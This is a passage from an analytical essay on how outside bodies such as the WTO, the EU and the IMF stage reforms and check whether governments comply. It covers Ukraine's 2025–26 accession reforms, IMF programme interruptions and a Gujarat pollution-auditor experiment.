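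A government that applies to the WTO may already have decided to reform, so Tang and Wei also separated the date of application from the date of entry. Growth rose for a few years after application, faded, then rose again as entry approached. Existing members largely controlled the date of entry. China, for instance, could not join until it reached a bilateral agreement with Mexico, the last member to settle. Tang and Wei also ran a correction for unmeasured selection and found no significant bias, but that test relies partly on the same kind of distributional assumption that Simmons and Hopkins criticised in von Stein's work.

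The two groups of entrants differed in more than their negotiations. Fourteen of the 25 countries in the negotiated group were moving from communism to a market economy, and many were signing agreements with the EU at the same time. Tang and Wei concede they cannot easily separate the two influences. Among the remaining countries, growth still rose significantly in the first two years, though by less.

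They then asked which countries gained most from making more promises. For the 15 countries that had joined since 1995, they counted the commitments in each accession report and compared them with World Bank ratings of regulation and the rule of law. More commitments were associated with a larger rise in growth where those ratings were poor. A government with weak courts may gain more from an outside promise because investors have less reason to trust its domestic ones. With only 15 countries, though, a few unusual cases could produce this pattern.

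*Commiting to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini, 2021), a draft working paper, gives a larger estimate. Five years after joining under the WTO's rules, the 36 economies it studied were an estimated 44 per cent larger than they would have been outside. The paper tracked reform before entry through the questions that existing members asked and the applicant answered, and after entry through how quickly each country made its promised tariff cuts.

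The 44 per cent accumulates over eleven years centred on the date of entry, so it includes growth from before the countries were members. It is equivalent to about 3.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Income per person in these countries grew by an average of 3.8 per cent a year in the five years before entry and 5.2 per cent in the five years after. The estimate therefore implies that they would have grown by only about 1 per cent a year without accession, which is possible but pessimistic.

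The raw averages also give less support to the contrast between hard and easy entry. Growth rose by 1.37 percentage points after negotiated entry, and by 1.30 points for the former colonies that entered between 1990 and 1994. A before-and-after comparison misses any gain that began during negotiations, which is what Brotto and colleagues set out to measure. But the government of a thriving economy may also answer questions and cut tariffs faster, so growth could be driving reform. To address this, they use instrumental variables, which are outside influences on reform that should not otherwise affect growth. Their earlier estimate was 30 per cent, and the differences between 20, 30 and 44 suggest that the result depends heavily on the sample and the method.

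### China's commitments

Growth is an indirect measure of whether a country has kept its commitments, and China's case shows why compliance is hard to measure directly. China's accession report contained 147 commitments, covering trade as well as matters such as judicial review and the even enforcement of laws. The median for the 15 countries in Tang and Wei's count was 27. American officials have long accused China of not keeping its commitments.

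In 2004 the United States complained to the WTO that China's tax rebates favoured domestic makers of computer chips, contrary to the terms on which China had joined. China agreed to end the rebates. The outcome shows that a specific promise could change Chinese policy when a powerful trading partner was ready to enforce it. It is little guide to the promises that nobody litigated, because governments tend to bring cases they think they can prove, and a tax rebate is easier to prove than local courts' favouritism towards state companies.

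Tang and Wei looked for a record of which commitments each new member had kept and found none. The WTO's regular reviews mainly clarify a country's policies, and WTO staff told Tang and Wei that the reviews could not serve as a checklist. China's critics and defenders can therefore both cite real cases, but those cases don't establish what share of its 147 commitments China has met.

### What an anchor adds

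An outside standard can be useful to outsiders even if it changes nobody's conduct. Von Stein suggests that Article VIII works as a screening device because meeting the IMF's expectations takes enough effort to discourage governments that don't intend to comply. Investors can therefore infer that a country that has signed is more likely to comply. They can infer this only while joining is demanding. When a country could join the GATT by sending a notification, investors learned very little from its joining.

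An anchor also seems to have the most effect when entry is demanding. While an applicant was still outside the WTO, existing members could insist on reforms, and its growth began to rise. The currency dispute does not settle how much of the improvement before signing was due to the treaty, but it gives reason to expect a smaller effect afterwards. Even on the lowest estimates that Simmons and Hopkins accept for the sake of argument, a country one year after its last restriction had an 11 per cent chance of reimposing restrictions if it had signed, compared with 24 per cent if it had not.

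That protection is useful in the first years after a reform, when a relapse is most likely. But it did not stop Korea and Singapore, which had both accepted Article VIII, from restricting payments during the financial turmoil of 1996 and 1997. Simmons counts both among the countries with otherwise exemplary records.

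## How reforms are staged and paid for step by step

Outside bodies usually divide a long list of reforms into stages and release part of the reward at each one, because a single decision at the end is a clumsy way to enforce the whole list. A benchmark is a stated reform that the outside body must judge complete before the next stage opens. A tranche is an instalment of the reward that the outside body releases once the government has met the conditions for it.

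Each stage follows much the same steps. The outside body sets a condition, and the government sends evidence of having met it. Officials assess the evidence, and a political body decides whether to act on their assessment. The government then receives money or permission to move to the next stage. Many arrangements also include a reversal clause that sets out what the government loses if it later undoes the reform.

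### One stage of EU accession

The EU divides its body of law into 33 negotiating chapters, such as food safety or public procurement. The European Commission's *Enhancing the accession process* (2020), a plan for the Western Balkans, grouped them into six clusters. A candidate opens each cluster as a whole, then provisionally closes its chapters one at a time. The "fundamentals" cluster, which covers the courts, corruption, basic rights and public administration, opens first and closes last. Until a candidate meets this cluster's interim benchmarks on the rule of law, it cannot provisionally close any other chapter.

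In June 2026, the member states set out their demands of Ukraine in the Council of the EU's *European Union Common Position* (2026). Ukraine must take politics out of the post of Prosecutor General, partly by making selection and dismissal more transparent. It must allow the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) to investigate the leadership of the president's office and the heads of regional administrations. It must also let SAPO, the specialised prosecutor's office that works with NABU, open cases against members of parliament without the Prosecutor General's approval.

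In addition to new laws, the EU's Council wants a solid record of investigations, prosecutions and convictions for corruption, especially final convictions of senior people. The Commission assesses this evidence in its annual reports, using outside ratings where they help, and member states can send their own experts to monitor reforms on site. The Commission also prepares a separate assessment, known as the IBAR, for the interim benchmarks.

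European Pravda's *Draft EU common position on first negotiating cluster for Ukraine* (2026) explains that all 27 member states had to approve the document that opened the fundamentals cluster, so any one of them could block it. Hungary had refused for months. The Commission responded with "frontloading", which European Pravda's *EU opens "technical talks" with Ukraine on three clusters* (2026) describes as a way for Ukraine to do the technical and legislative work before the formal opening. The cluster opened in June, after Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced an agreement with Ukraine.

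Even then, Hungary's concerns affected the timetable. Two more clusters were due to open on 13 October, provided Ukraine first passed a law expanding protections for its Hungarian-speaking minority, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Everything you need to know about EU's first step* (2026). EU membership does require protecting minority rights, but a government with a veto can choose which of the membership conditions becomes urgent.

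A candidate that meets the interim benchmarks on the rule of law is allowed to close negotiating chapters, and its talks can then move much faster. Montenegro had provisionally closed only three chapters in twelve years of talks when it met these benchmarks in June 2024. By November 2026 it had closed 21, and the Commission believed it had met the conditions for the other 12, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). These figures may exaggerate how much reform sped up, because Montenegro could have done some of the work while it waited for permission to close chapters.

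The Commission's 2020 plan also allows member states to suspend negotiations with a candidate, in one area or altogether, and to reopen closed chapters. The EU can reduce the candidate's funding, except for support to civil society, and withdraw benefits such as access to EU programmes. In serious cases the Commission can propose such steps at any time, and the plan mentions reverse qualified majority voting, under which a proposal passes unless a large majority of member states votes against it. No agreement on one chapter is final until the two sides have agreed on all of them.

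### Stages that pay in money

The Ukraine Facility, an EU fund of up to €50 billion for 2024 to 2027, works in a similar way but pays out cash. Ukraine agreed a plan that lists reforms and the quarter each is due. Ukraine submits a payment request with evidence, the Commission assesses each step, and the Council decides. If Ukraine misses a step, the EU withholds the sum attached to that step and pays the rest. Ukraine then has twelve months to finish the step and claim the money.

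The Western Balkans Growth Plan applies the same idea to Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. It offers up to €6 billion in grants and cheap loans over the same years. Each government drafts a reform agenda, and the Commission releases money twice a year for completed steps.

The IMF relies more on prior actions, which are steps a government must take before the IMF's Executive Board approves a loan. Examples include getting a budget through parliament or raising energy prices. Later instalments depend on regular reviews, in which IMF staff check numerical targets, such as a limit on the deficit, and progress on structural reforms. The Board can excuse a missed target if the lapse was small or the government has corrected it. Otherwise it can delay the review and the whole instalment.

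A government that misses one step out of ten loses part of a payment from the Ukraine Facility, but might lose all of a payment from the IMF. The IMF's method puts more pressure on the government to complete the hardest step. It also makes the IMF more reluctant to withhold a payment, because doing so could push the country into default.

If a government undoes a prior action after the IMF has paid out, the IMF cannot normally demand the money back. It can withhold the next instalment, or ask for early repayment if the government obtained the money with false information.

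### An example with three reforms

Suppose an outside body has 100 to offer a government for three reforms that would cost the government 10, 20 and 40. The government must carry them out in that order and is indifferent to delay.

If the outside body pays everything at the end and the government trusts it completely, the government spends 70 to receive 100 and carries out all three reforms. If it thinks the payment is only 50 per cent likely, it expects to receive 50 for a cost of 70, so it does nothing, even though the first reform would cost only 10.

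Three equal payments of 33 solve that problem but give the government a reason to stop before the last reform. It gains 23 from the first reform and 13 from the second. The third would cost 40 and bring a payment of only 33, so the government stops with a gain of 36 instead of finishing with 29.

Payments of 15, 25 and 60 follow the costs more closely. The government gains 5, 5 and 20, so it completes all three reforms. If it thinks the last payment is only 50 per cent likely, that payment is worth 30 to it. The third reform still costs 40, so the government stops after the second.

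| Payments | Reforms completed if the government trusts every payment | Reforms completed if the last payment is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at the end | 3 | 0 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 2 | 2 |
| 15, 25, 60 | 3 | 2 |

Instalments secure the early steps when trust is low, but they can leave the hardest step undone. They can also lower the level of trust needed for the last step. With a single payment of 100, the government must think payment is at least 70 per cent likely. With payments of 15, 25 and 60, it must think the last one is at least 67 per cent likely (40 divided by 60). The outside body can lower this to 57 per cent by paying exactly 10 and 20 for the first two reforms and keeping 70 for the third. If trust is below that, no division of the 100 will produce all three reforms.

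The same doubt weakens the reversal clause. Suppose that, after collecting the first two payments, the government could recover 12 by undoing the second reform, and that the outside body would then cancel the third payment. A government that trusts the last payment expects to gain 20 from the final stage, so it keeps the second reform. If it thinks the payment is only 50 per cent likely, it does not plan to carry out the final stage anyway, so it would lose nothing from the cancellation and undoes the reform. To prevent this, the outside body would need the power to take back the 25 it had already paid.

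### Ukraine's reforms in 2025 and 2026

On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that gave the Prosecutor General power over NABU and SAPO, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day. Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, and European leaders warned that the law put Ukraine's bid to join the EU at risk. On 31 July parliament voted to restore the agencies' independence.

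The reversal took nine days, far less time than the EU would have needed for a formal assessment. The prospect of losing EU money and membership probably mattered, but so did the protests, and each strengthened the other because protesters could point to what the country stood to lose. The new law mostly restored the rules that had applied before July. A year later the Council was still asking Ukraine to let SAPO open cases against members of parliament without the Prosecutor General's approval.

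That same month, the Commission moved to withhold about €1.5 billion of a planned €4.5 billion payment from the Ukraine Facility. Ukraine had completed 13 of the 16 steps due. It had not passed a decentralisation law, reformed the agency that manages seized assets, or selected new judges for its anti-corruption court. These steps had come due months before the July law, so the reduction was not a punishment for it. The three missing steps were less than a fifth of the list but accounted for about a third of the money, because the Facility attaches larger sums to some steps than to others.

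On 10 December 2025, Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, and Taras Kachka, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister for European integration, agreed on ten priority rule-of-law reforms. Eleven months later, the Commission reported that the plan "remains mostly outstanding". According to the Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (2026), the Commission's report found that Ukraine had adopted no laws that significantly improved its legal framework against corruption and had made no progress in matching EU law on organised crime. Ukraine was also still resisting a role for independent international experts in nominating judges.

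Enforcement went better than legislation. NABU and SAPO continued to win final convictions in high-level cases, including against judges and top state officials. TVN24's *Komisja Europejska stawia warunki Ukrainie* reports that the Commission raised its rating of Ukraine's preparation against corruption because of these convictions. This reversed the usual pattern of formal compliance, because agencies that already had some independence kept working while parliament delayed the laws that would have protected them. They still need that protection. According to UNN's *Ukraine's Accession to the EU* (2026), the Commission's report also describes pressure on them from parts of the state and law enforcement. The courts also had 2,505 vacant posts.

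Official forecasts for Ukraine's EU accession talks diverged during the year. In May, Kachka told parliament that Ukraine had 145 EU requirements to meet, all of them realistic, and could close most chapters within 12 to 18 months, as European Pravda's *Kachka* (2026) reports. In November the Commission estimated that Ukraine could close seven of the 33 chapters by the end of 2027. Ukraine officially aims to finish negotiations by the end of 2028, and the Commission wrote that this would require faster reform. Ukrinform's *EC adopts Enlargement Package* shows that the Commission had written nearly the same sentence a year earlier.

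The slow pace had few consequences partly because the EU does not want Ukraine to run out of money during a war. A senior EU official told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's funding had been "completely driven by the war". A government that expects to get most of the money anyway has less reason to pass a law that weakens its own control over prosecutors.

The war also makes reform harder, whatever the incentives. On 1 December, Kos said the most difficult part of her job was holding Ukraine to the same standard as other candidates. For the first half of 2026, Hungary's veto would have stopped Ukraine from opening any cluster even if it had passed all ten reforms.

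Reform sped up once the clusters began to open. The Commission noted a "renewed focus" on reform, and in October it set up a joint task force with Ukraine to finish the rule-of-law reforms in about four months. But Ukraine had also appointed a new prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, in July, so the improvement may be due as much to him as to the better prospects of membership.

At the start of December 2026, Ukraine had opened four of the six clusters and expected to open the other two around the 15th. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Demanding reforms from war-time Ukraine 'most-difficult' but necessary part of job* (2026), the Commission estimates that Ukraine could meet the interim benchmarks by the end of June 2027. Ukraine hopes to meet them sooner, as does Lithuania, which will chair the Council's meetings in the first half of 2027. Until it meets them, Ukraine can keep opening clusters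 but cannot close a chapter.

### Results of the Growth Plan

The Growth Plan tests whether money can keep reform going in countries that do not expect to join the EU soon. North Macedonia is the most encouraging case. Its accession is stuck because it has not amended its constitution to include Bulgarians among the country's named peoples, yet Babel reports that the Commission found it was stepping up its reforms under the plan. A government can evidently keep making smaller reforms for money while it refuses the one that would unblock membership.

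Politicians in Bosnia and Herzegovina could not agree on a reform agenda and repeatedly missed deadlines for submitting one, so in 2025 the EU cut the country's allocation by about a tenth, or more than €100 million. Bosnia submitted its agenda that September. In November 2026 it still had to adopt key laws on the judiciary and appoint a chief negotiator before it could move to the next stage of accession.

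The plan has also delivered benefits other than cash. Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia have joined the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which makes transfers in euros faster and cheaper. To join, they had to align their rules on payments and money laundering with the EU's. Few politicians had reason to object, because the reforms were technical and led directly to the benefit.

Results on the rule of law have been weaker. Serbia has the same access to the Growth Plan as its neighbours, but it made no progress in its accession negotiations during the Commission's latest reporting period. Spread over four years and six governments, the plan's €6 billion comes to less than €100 a year for each inhabitant, and a leader whose position depends on controlling the courts is unlikely to give up that control for that amount.

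Albania and Montenegro have done much better than Serbia, but this is weak evidence that the Growth Plan's money led to reforms. Both countries have a closer prospect of membership, with Albania opening all six negotiating clusters in just over a year, and they may have made the reforms in order to join.

### Benefits before membership

In October 2026 the Commission proposed offering more benefits of this kind through a broader system of gradual integration, in which candidates would take part in individual EU policies and receive some of the benefits before they join. The idea goes back at least to a French proposal of November 2019. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) lists that proposal's four principles as gradual accession, rigorous conditions, concrete benefits and reversibility.

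Candidates already take part in several EU schemes. Ukraine joined the EU's mobile roaming area in January 2026, and Ukrainians can take part in the Erasmus student exchange. The Commission now intends to review every EU policy area, agency and programme to determine what it could offer candidates and when. Kos mentioned energy, transport, digital policy, AI, security and defence, according to Babel's *Єврокомісія ухвалила пакет змін до правил*. The Commission would review each country's participation in yearly talks, starting in the first quarter of 2027. Participation would remain "conditional and revocable", as Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission adopts documents on EU preparation for future enlargement* reports, and would not replace full membership.

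The Commission had also considered a much bolder plan, "reverse enlargement", under which some candidates would have joined immediately with limited rights that the EU could withdraw. It dropped the plan after several large member states objected, according to Il Foglio's *The EU has lost its enthusiasm for enlargement* (2026).

In the October package, the Commission also suggested that member states open clusters and take other intermediate decisions by qualified majority, which usually means 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population (The Brussels Times, *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*). One government could then no longer hold up a candidate at every stage, although each would keep its veto over final entry. But member states would have to agree unanimously to give up their vetoes over intermediate decisions,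 and Mondaq (2026) considers a general surrender of foreign policy vetoes the least likely of the Commission's requests to succeed.

The main argument for early benefits is that lower roaming charges or cheaper bank transfers can arrive before the next election. Early benefits also give exporters who rely on cheap euro payments a reason to oppose a government that puts those payments at risk. And a civil service that has run an EU programme for several years will be better prepared for membership.

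Critics say early benefits could replace membership. Il Foglio reports fears of a new "waiting room", in which candidates receive enough to keep them quiet and member states feel less pressure to admit them. According to a summary by BCSDN, a network of civil society groups in the Balkans, an analysis by the Balkans in Europe Policy Advisory Group warns that rewarding limited reforms would weaken the principle that candidates advance on merit.

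Both objections concern how much of the reward is left for the end. In the example above, if the outside body has handed over 70 of its 100 before the third reform, the remaining 30 is less than the 40 that reform costs, so the government stops. The Commission's other proposals would reduce the final reward further. New members would wait years for full farm subsidies and regional funds, and Ukraine would face strict limits on both subsidies and market access for its most sensitive farm products. Farming is one of the industries where Ukraine has the most to gain from membership, and its government has suggested it will not accept restrictions on its access to the EU's single market.

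Unlike the payments in the example, the early benefits continue year after year, and the EU can withdraw them. A candidate with 70 in continuing benefits that refuses the last reform might lose those benefits as well as the final 30. If it believed the EU would withdraw them, it would have good reason to finish. But ending a country's access to euro payments or student exchanges would hurt companies and students who had no part in the decision, some of them in the EU. It would also penalise a neighbour that the member states were trying to keep close.

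## Why compliance stalls

Governments often stop partway through a reform programme, after accepting its conditions and receiving some of the reward. In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis followed 763 IMF lending programmes from 1980 to 2015. Compliance problems interrupted 512 of them, about two-thirds, and 291 of those never resumed.

The researchers counted a programme as interrupted if one of the IMF's regular reviews finished more than 90 days late for a short-term loan, or more than 180 days late for a longer one. If the IMF never completed the review, they counted the interruption as permanent. Interruptions are an imperfect measure of broken promises, because an administrative delay or a change of leadership can also hold up a review.

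### Unable or unwilling

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes assumed that a government that signs a treaty usually means to keep it. They reasoned that when a government fails to comply, the text is probably ambiguous or the government lacks the means or time, so help should work better than punishment. Scholars call this the management view.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom defended the enforcement view, which holds that governments break promises because they gain by doing so. On this view, advice will not persuade a prime minister to create a court that may convict his allies, and he will do so only for a larger reward or under a more credible threat.

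If incapacity is the main reason compliance stalls, failures should be most common where administrations are weak, whatever the reform. If incentives matter more, failures should be concentrated in reforms that hurt powerful people, even in capable states. Incapacity cannot easily explain why a government that was making progress suddenly stops, because a civil service improves or decays slowly.

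### Reforms that threaten the people who must pass them

Georgia suddenly stopped adopting EU rules. It had adopted enough of them to secure visa-free travel in 2017. After it applied for membership in 2022, the EU asked for twelve sets of reforms, including more independent courts and "de-oligarchisation", meaning less political influence for the very rich. Bidzina Ivanishvili, the country's richest man, had founded the governing party, Georgian Dream, and still dominated it.

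The EU made Georgia a candidate in December 2023. In May 2024, Georgia's parliament passed a law requiring organisations that got more than 20 per cent of their money from abroad to register as serving a foreign power. Many election monitors and anti-corruption groups relied on foreign money. EU leaders warned that the law had in effect halted accession. On 28 November 2024, a month after a disputed election, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that Georgia would not seek to open accession negotiations before the end of 2028.

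Polls showed that about four in five Georgians wanted to join the EU, and the constitution obliged the government to pursue membership. Kobakhidze accused the EU of blackmail and said Georgia would still be ready to join by 2030. But the reforms would have made it easier for courts, journalists and voters to remove his party from power. Incapacity is unlikely to explain why the reforms stalled, since parliament needed only ten days to override the president's veto of the registration law.

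IMF programmes show a similar pattern across many countries. Structural conditions require changes to laws or institutions, such as selling a state company, while stabilisation conditions set numerical targets, such as a limit on the budget deficit. Reinsberg and colleagues found that structural conditions made programme interruptions more likely and stabilisation conditions did not.

| Subject of the conditions | Uninterrupted programmes | Interrupted programmes |
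|---|---|---|
| Public-sector pay, pensions and staffing | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Privatisation | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Prices and subsidies | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Fiscal policy | 3.00 | 3.39 |
| Trade and foreign payments | 2.65 | 2.55 |

Only the differences in the first three rows are large enough to distinguish from chance. Privatisation threatens managers and workers in state companies, and public-sector reform threatens the civil servants who would have to carry it out. But a deficit target lets the government choose whose spending to cut, and a later government can restore the money. This pattern favours the enforcement view, although selling a company is also harder to administer than cutting a budget.

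In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003), Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues also concluded that implementation depends mainly on domestic politics. They measured implementation by program interruptions, compliance with conditions and the share of promised money the IMF paid out. Strong special interests, political instability and ethnic and linguistic divisions all weakened implementation. Neither the number and type of conditions nor the IMF's own effort made a material difference.

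*What Determines the Success or Failure of Fund-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2001), an earlier version of their work, covered programmes approved between 1992 and 1998, a much shorter period than later studies covered. Their list of domestic causes also includes inefficient bureaucracies, which the Chayeses would have called incapacity.

### States that lack the means

The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) examined 133 programmes that were running between September 2011 and the end of 2017, and found more support for the management view. Stronger institutions were crucial to completing a programme, while political developments had no significant effect and outside shocks had only a weak one. Heads of IMF missions blamed problems on weak capacity and a lack of commitment, but government officials blamed unexpected events.

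Under IMF guidance, staff should ask less of fragile states, which have few trained officials and little control over events. But these states received about as many structural conditions as other borrowers, and the conditions were about as demanding. Around half of their programmes went off track, a higher share than among other borrowers.

Other evidence on capacity is less clear. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) covers 668 programmes from 1980 to 2009 and finds no measurable link between an index of state capacity and permanent interruptions. An index for a whole country may miss the weakness of the one office that has to carry out a reform. The pattern that the IMF's reviewers found in a smaller set of programmes may also be specific to the years after the financial crisis.

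### Copying the form of a working institution

A state that cannot make an institution work can still earn rewards by copying its outward form, much as a harmless snake with the colours of a venomous one gets some of the same protection. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call this "isomorphic mimicry" in *Looking Like a State* (2013).

A lender that wants a government to buy its supplies honestly cannot watch every contract, but it can check whether the country has a procurement law, an oversight board and a website. A ministry can show results within a year by copying another country's law. If it tries instead to change how its staff buy things, it must experiment, will make mistakes, and may have nothing to show at the next review. Its officials therefore have good reason to copy the law, and the lender's staff, who also have to report progress, have good reason to accept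 it.

The new board then has to supervise large contracts before its members have learned to handle small ones. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this "premature load bearing". Under the strain, staff return to their old habits, and the lender may respond by asking for another law.

Imitation differs from false reporting because the law and the board really exist. Ministers may resort to it because they don't want honest procurement, or because they want it but don't know how to achieve it. An outsider who sees only the law and the board can't tell which reason applies, which is partly why the dispute between the management and enforcement views is hard to settle.

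The IMF's figures also show that a government can meet many conditions without completing its programme. Governments met 82 per cent of their structural conditions, on time or late, up from 76 per cent in the previous review period. They met the less demanding ones more often. Yet the share of programmes that went off track midway roughly doubled. The 82 per cent figure is also too high, because the IMF's database leaves out reviews that never took place, and with them many of the worst failures.

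### Too many conditions, or unclear ones

Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis argue that many IMF programmes require more than even a willing government could deliver. Of the 668 programmes in the smaller, separate dataset, 371 were interrupted, and 241 of those never resumed. Reinsberg and colleagues compared permanent interruptions with the number of binding conditions (those that can hold up an instalment) in a programme's first year.

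The study controlled for other influences one group at a time, including the country's income, currency reserves and debt; its elections, civil wars and veto players; its ties to powerful IMF members; and its previous failures. In every version of the analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions was associated with at least a 2.4 per cent higher likelihood of permanent interruption. The domestic political measures had no significant effect.

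A government's commitment to reform, which was not measured, could affect both the conditions it receives and its chance of failure. To account for this, the researchers used an instrumental variable that combined the number of countries borrowing from the IMF in a given year with the number of conditions each country usually received. The estimated effect then rose to at least 11.5 per cent.

One explanation for the excessive number of conditions in IMF programmes is how the IMF writes them. A regional department with knowledge of the country drafts the plan, and specialist departments then add conditions they care about. Staff prefer not to take disagreements to senior managers, so the additions usually stay. IMF staff told the IMF's own evaluators that the organisation rewarded toughness more than realism. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian later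 said that nobody had expected the country to meet them all. Governments sign such agreements because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions.

This account also fits the finding that the number of conditions was linked to failure mainly in ordinary loans, which senior managers and major shareholders tend to approve without much scrutiny. There was no such link in loans the IMF hurried through because the borrower was important. But important borrowers may also get more waivers, which would weaken the link even if their programmes were just as unrealistic.

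In the 763-programme study, Reinsberg and colleagues looked separately at structural conditions. With other factors at their average values, the predicted chance of an interruption rose from 40.4 per cent with no structural conditions in the first year to 88.8 per cent with 43, the most in any programme. Their model uses the logarithm of the number of conditions, so the first few raise the chance most. The two published figures imply a chance of about 67 per cent with five conditions and 86 per cent with 30, so cutting a list from 43 to 30 would lower the predicted chance by only about three percentage points.

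The controls were similar to those in the smaller study, but the main instrument was the average number of conditions in other programmes that began in the same region and year. A regional crisis could weaken this method by leading the IMF to demand more reforms and making every government in the region less likely to comply. The researchers controlled for financial crises and American interest rates, which only partly addresses the problem. They also did not know which conditions each government had failed to meet.

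These results contradict the finding of Mourmouras and colleagues that the extent of conditionality hardly matters. The newer studies deserve more weight here because they cover many more programmes and do more to separate cause from correlation. They don't show that politics is unimportant, though. Elections and veto players are crude measures of who would lose from a reform, and each extra structural condition is likely to give another group a reason to resist. A long list of conditions can stop a government from complying by overloading its officials or by uniting its opponents, and the number of conditions doesn't show which happened.

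There is less evidence on vague conditions. When IMF staff examined a random sample of 12 programmes, they found that some objectives, such as more inclusive growth, were so broad that it was hard to judge which conditions were essential. But clarity alone is not enough, since the Western Balkans responded weakly to the EU's more precise conditions.

The IMF has also loosened its enforcement. After 2009 it stopped using structural conditions that required a formal waiver if a government missed them, and staff instead judged overall progress at each review. IMF staff found that this change had no effect on implementation. This is only weak evidence against the enforcement view, because the IMF could still withhold money by refusing to complete a review.

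### What a failed programme costs

An interrupted IMF programme can also make another one more likely. Reinsberg and colleagues describe a "dependency trap", in which a government accepts too many conditions, fails to meet them and loses investors' confidence. Private loans become more expensive, so the government returns to the IMF, whose staff respond to its weak finances with more conditions.

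They tested the middle of this chain using institutional investors' ratings of countries' creditworthiness. A permanent interruption was associated with a fall of about 1.8 points in the rating, or 27 per cent of a standard deviation, after controlling for the country's initial rating and the length, size and date of the loan. Temporary interruptions had no measurable effect. In monthly data for 30 emerging economies, borrowing costs rose when a programme ran into trouble, but the effect was weak and short-lived.

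They did not test the last step, the return to the IMF, but inferred it from earlier research. Borrowers did return often, averaging six programmes each over the period, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. A simpler explanation for some of this is that a country with deep economic problems will struggle to finish its programmes and keep needing loans. The IMF expects its poorest members to borrow repeatedly for that reason. The evidence that failed programmes damage a country's reputation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trap it in repeated borrowing.

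### When the rule-setter changes its demands

North Macedonia changed its name to settle a dispute with Greece that had blocked its path to the EU, and then faced new demands. Its prime minister, Zoran Zaev, agreed to the change with Greece in June 2018. Only about 37 per cent of voters took part in the referendum that September, too few to make it valid. The constitutional change needed 80 of the 120 votes in parliament, and it passed with 81 in January 2019.

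That October, France blocked the opening of negotiations and called for a stricter accession process. The Commission proposed one in February 2020, and the member states agreed to open talks the following month. In November, Bulgaria refused to approve the terms because of disputes over history and the Macedonian language. A compromise in 2022 allowed the talks to begin formally. But the EU would not open any cluster of negotiating chapters until North Macedonia amended its constitution to name its Bulgarian community, which numbered 3,504 in the 2021 census.

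The amendment requires another two-thirds majority. In 2024 the party that had opposed the name change won the election by a large margin, and its leader, Hristijan Mickoski, became prime minister and refused to pass the amendment on the EU's terms. Zaev's government had presented the new name as the way into the EU, and its opponents could now argue that another concession would only bring another demand. Supporters of the EU's position can reply that accession has always required unanimity and nobody had promised North Macedonia that the dispute with Greece would be the last.

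Incentives explain North Macedonia's refusal to amend its constitution better than incapacity or ambiguity does. The condition is clear, and adding a few words to a constitution takes almost no administrative work. But the incentives of existing EU members matter too. Greece, France and Bulgaria could each use a veto for their own purposes without being penalized, and each veto gave North Macedonians less reason to believe that reform would be rewarded. Turkey's reforms also lost momentum as its prospects of membership faded.

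Albania's experience supports this reading. The EU had tied Albania's bid to North Macedonia's, so Albania had to wait even though it had no such dispute with Bulgaria. The member states separated the two bids in September 2024, and Albania opened its first negotiating cluster within weeks, too soon for its administration to have improved much.

Mickoski has proposed that parliament pass the amendment now but delay its effect until the country joins the EU. North Macedonia would then make its second major concession only when it received the reward. Bulgaria has rejected the idea.

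## Who checks compliance, and how checking fails

A government that stops partway through its reforms loses the reward only if someone establishes that it has stopped. That check can fail at any of several points. Someone chooses what to measure, and someone else, often the party being checked, supplies the data. An auditor or official judges the result. Someone pays that auditor or official, and a minister or regulator may be able to overrule or ignore the judgment.

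The earlier formula for conditional rewards shows how much a weak check matters. Take the government that trusts the EU and expects to wait three years. It has a 0.9 chance of the reward if the EU judges that it has complied, and a 0.1 chance if the EU judges that it has not. Let s be the chance that the checker passes a government that has complied, and f the chance that the checker passes one that has not. Then

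p − q = 0.8 × (s − f).

With a perfect check (s = 1, f = 0), complying is worth 58, as before. If the checker also passes half of the governments that have not complied (f = 0.5), complying is worth only 29, less than its cost of 40. In this example, the government stops complying once f rises above about 31 per cent.

### When plants choose and pay their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court set up the system in 1996 because inspections by the regulator seemed to be failing. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

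Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court unsuccessfully to end the audit requirement because the regulator did not follow up on the audits.

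The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these audits. They chose 233 at random for a new system, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research, and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

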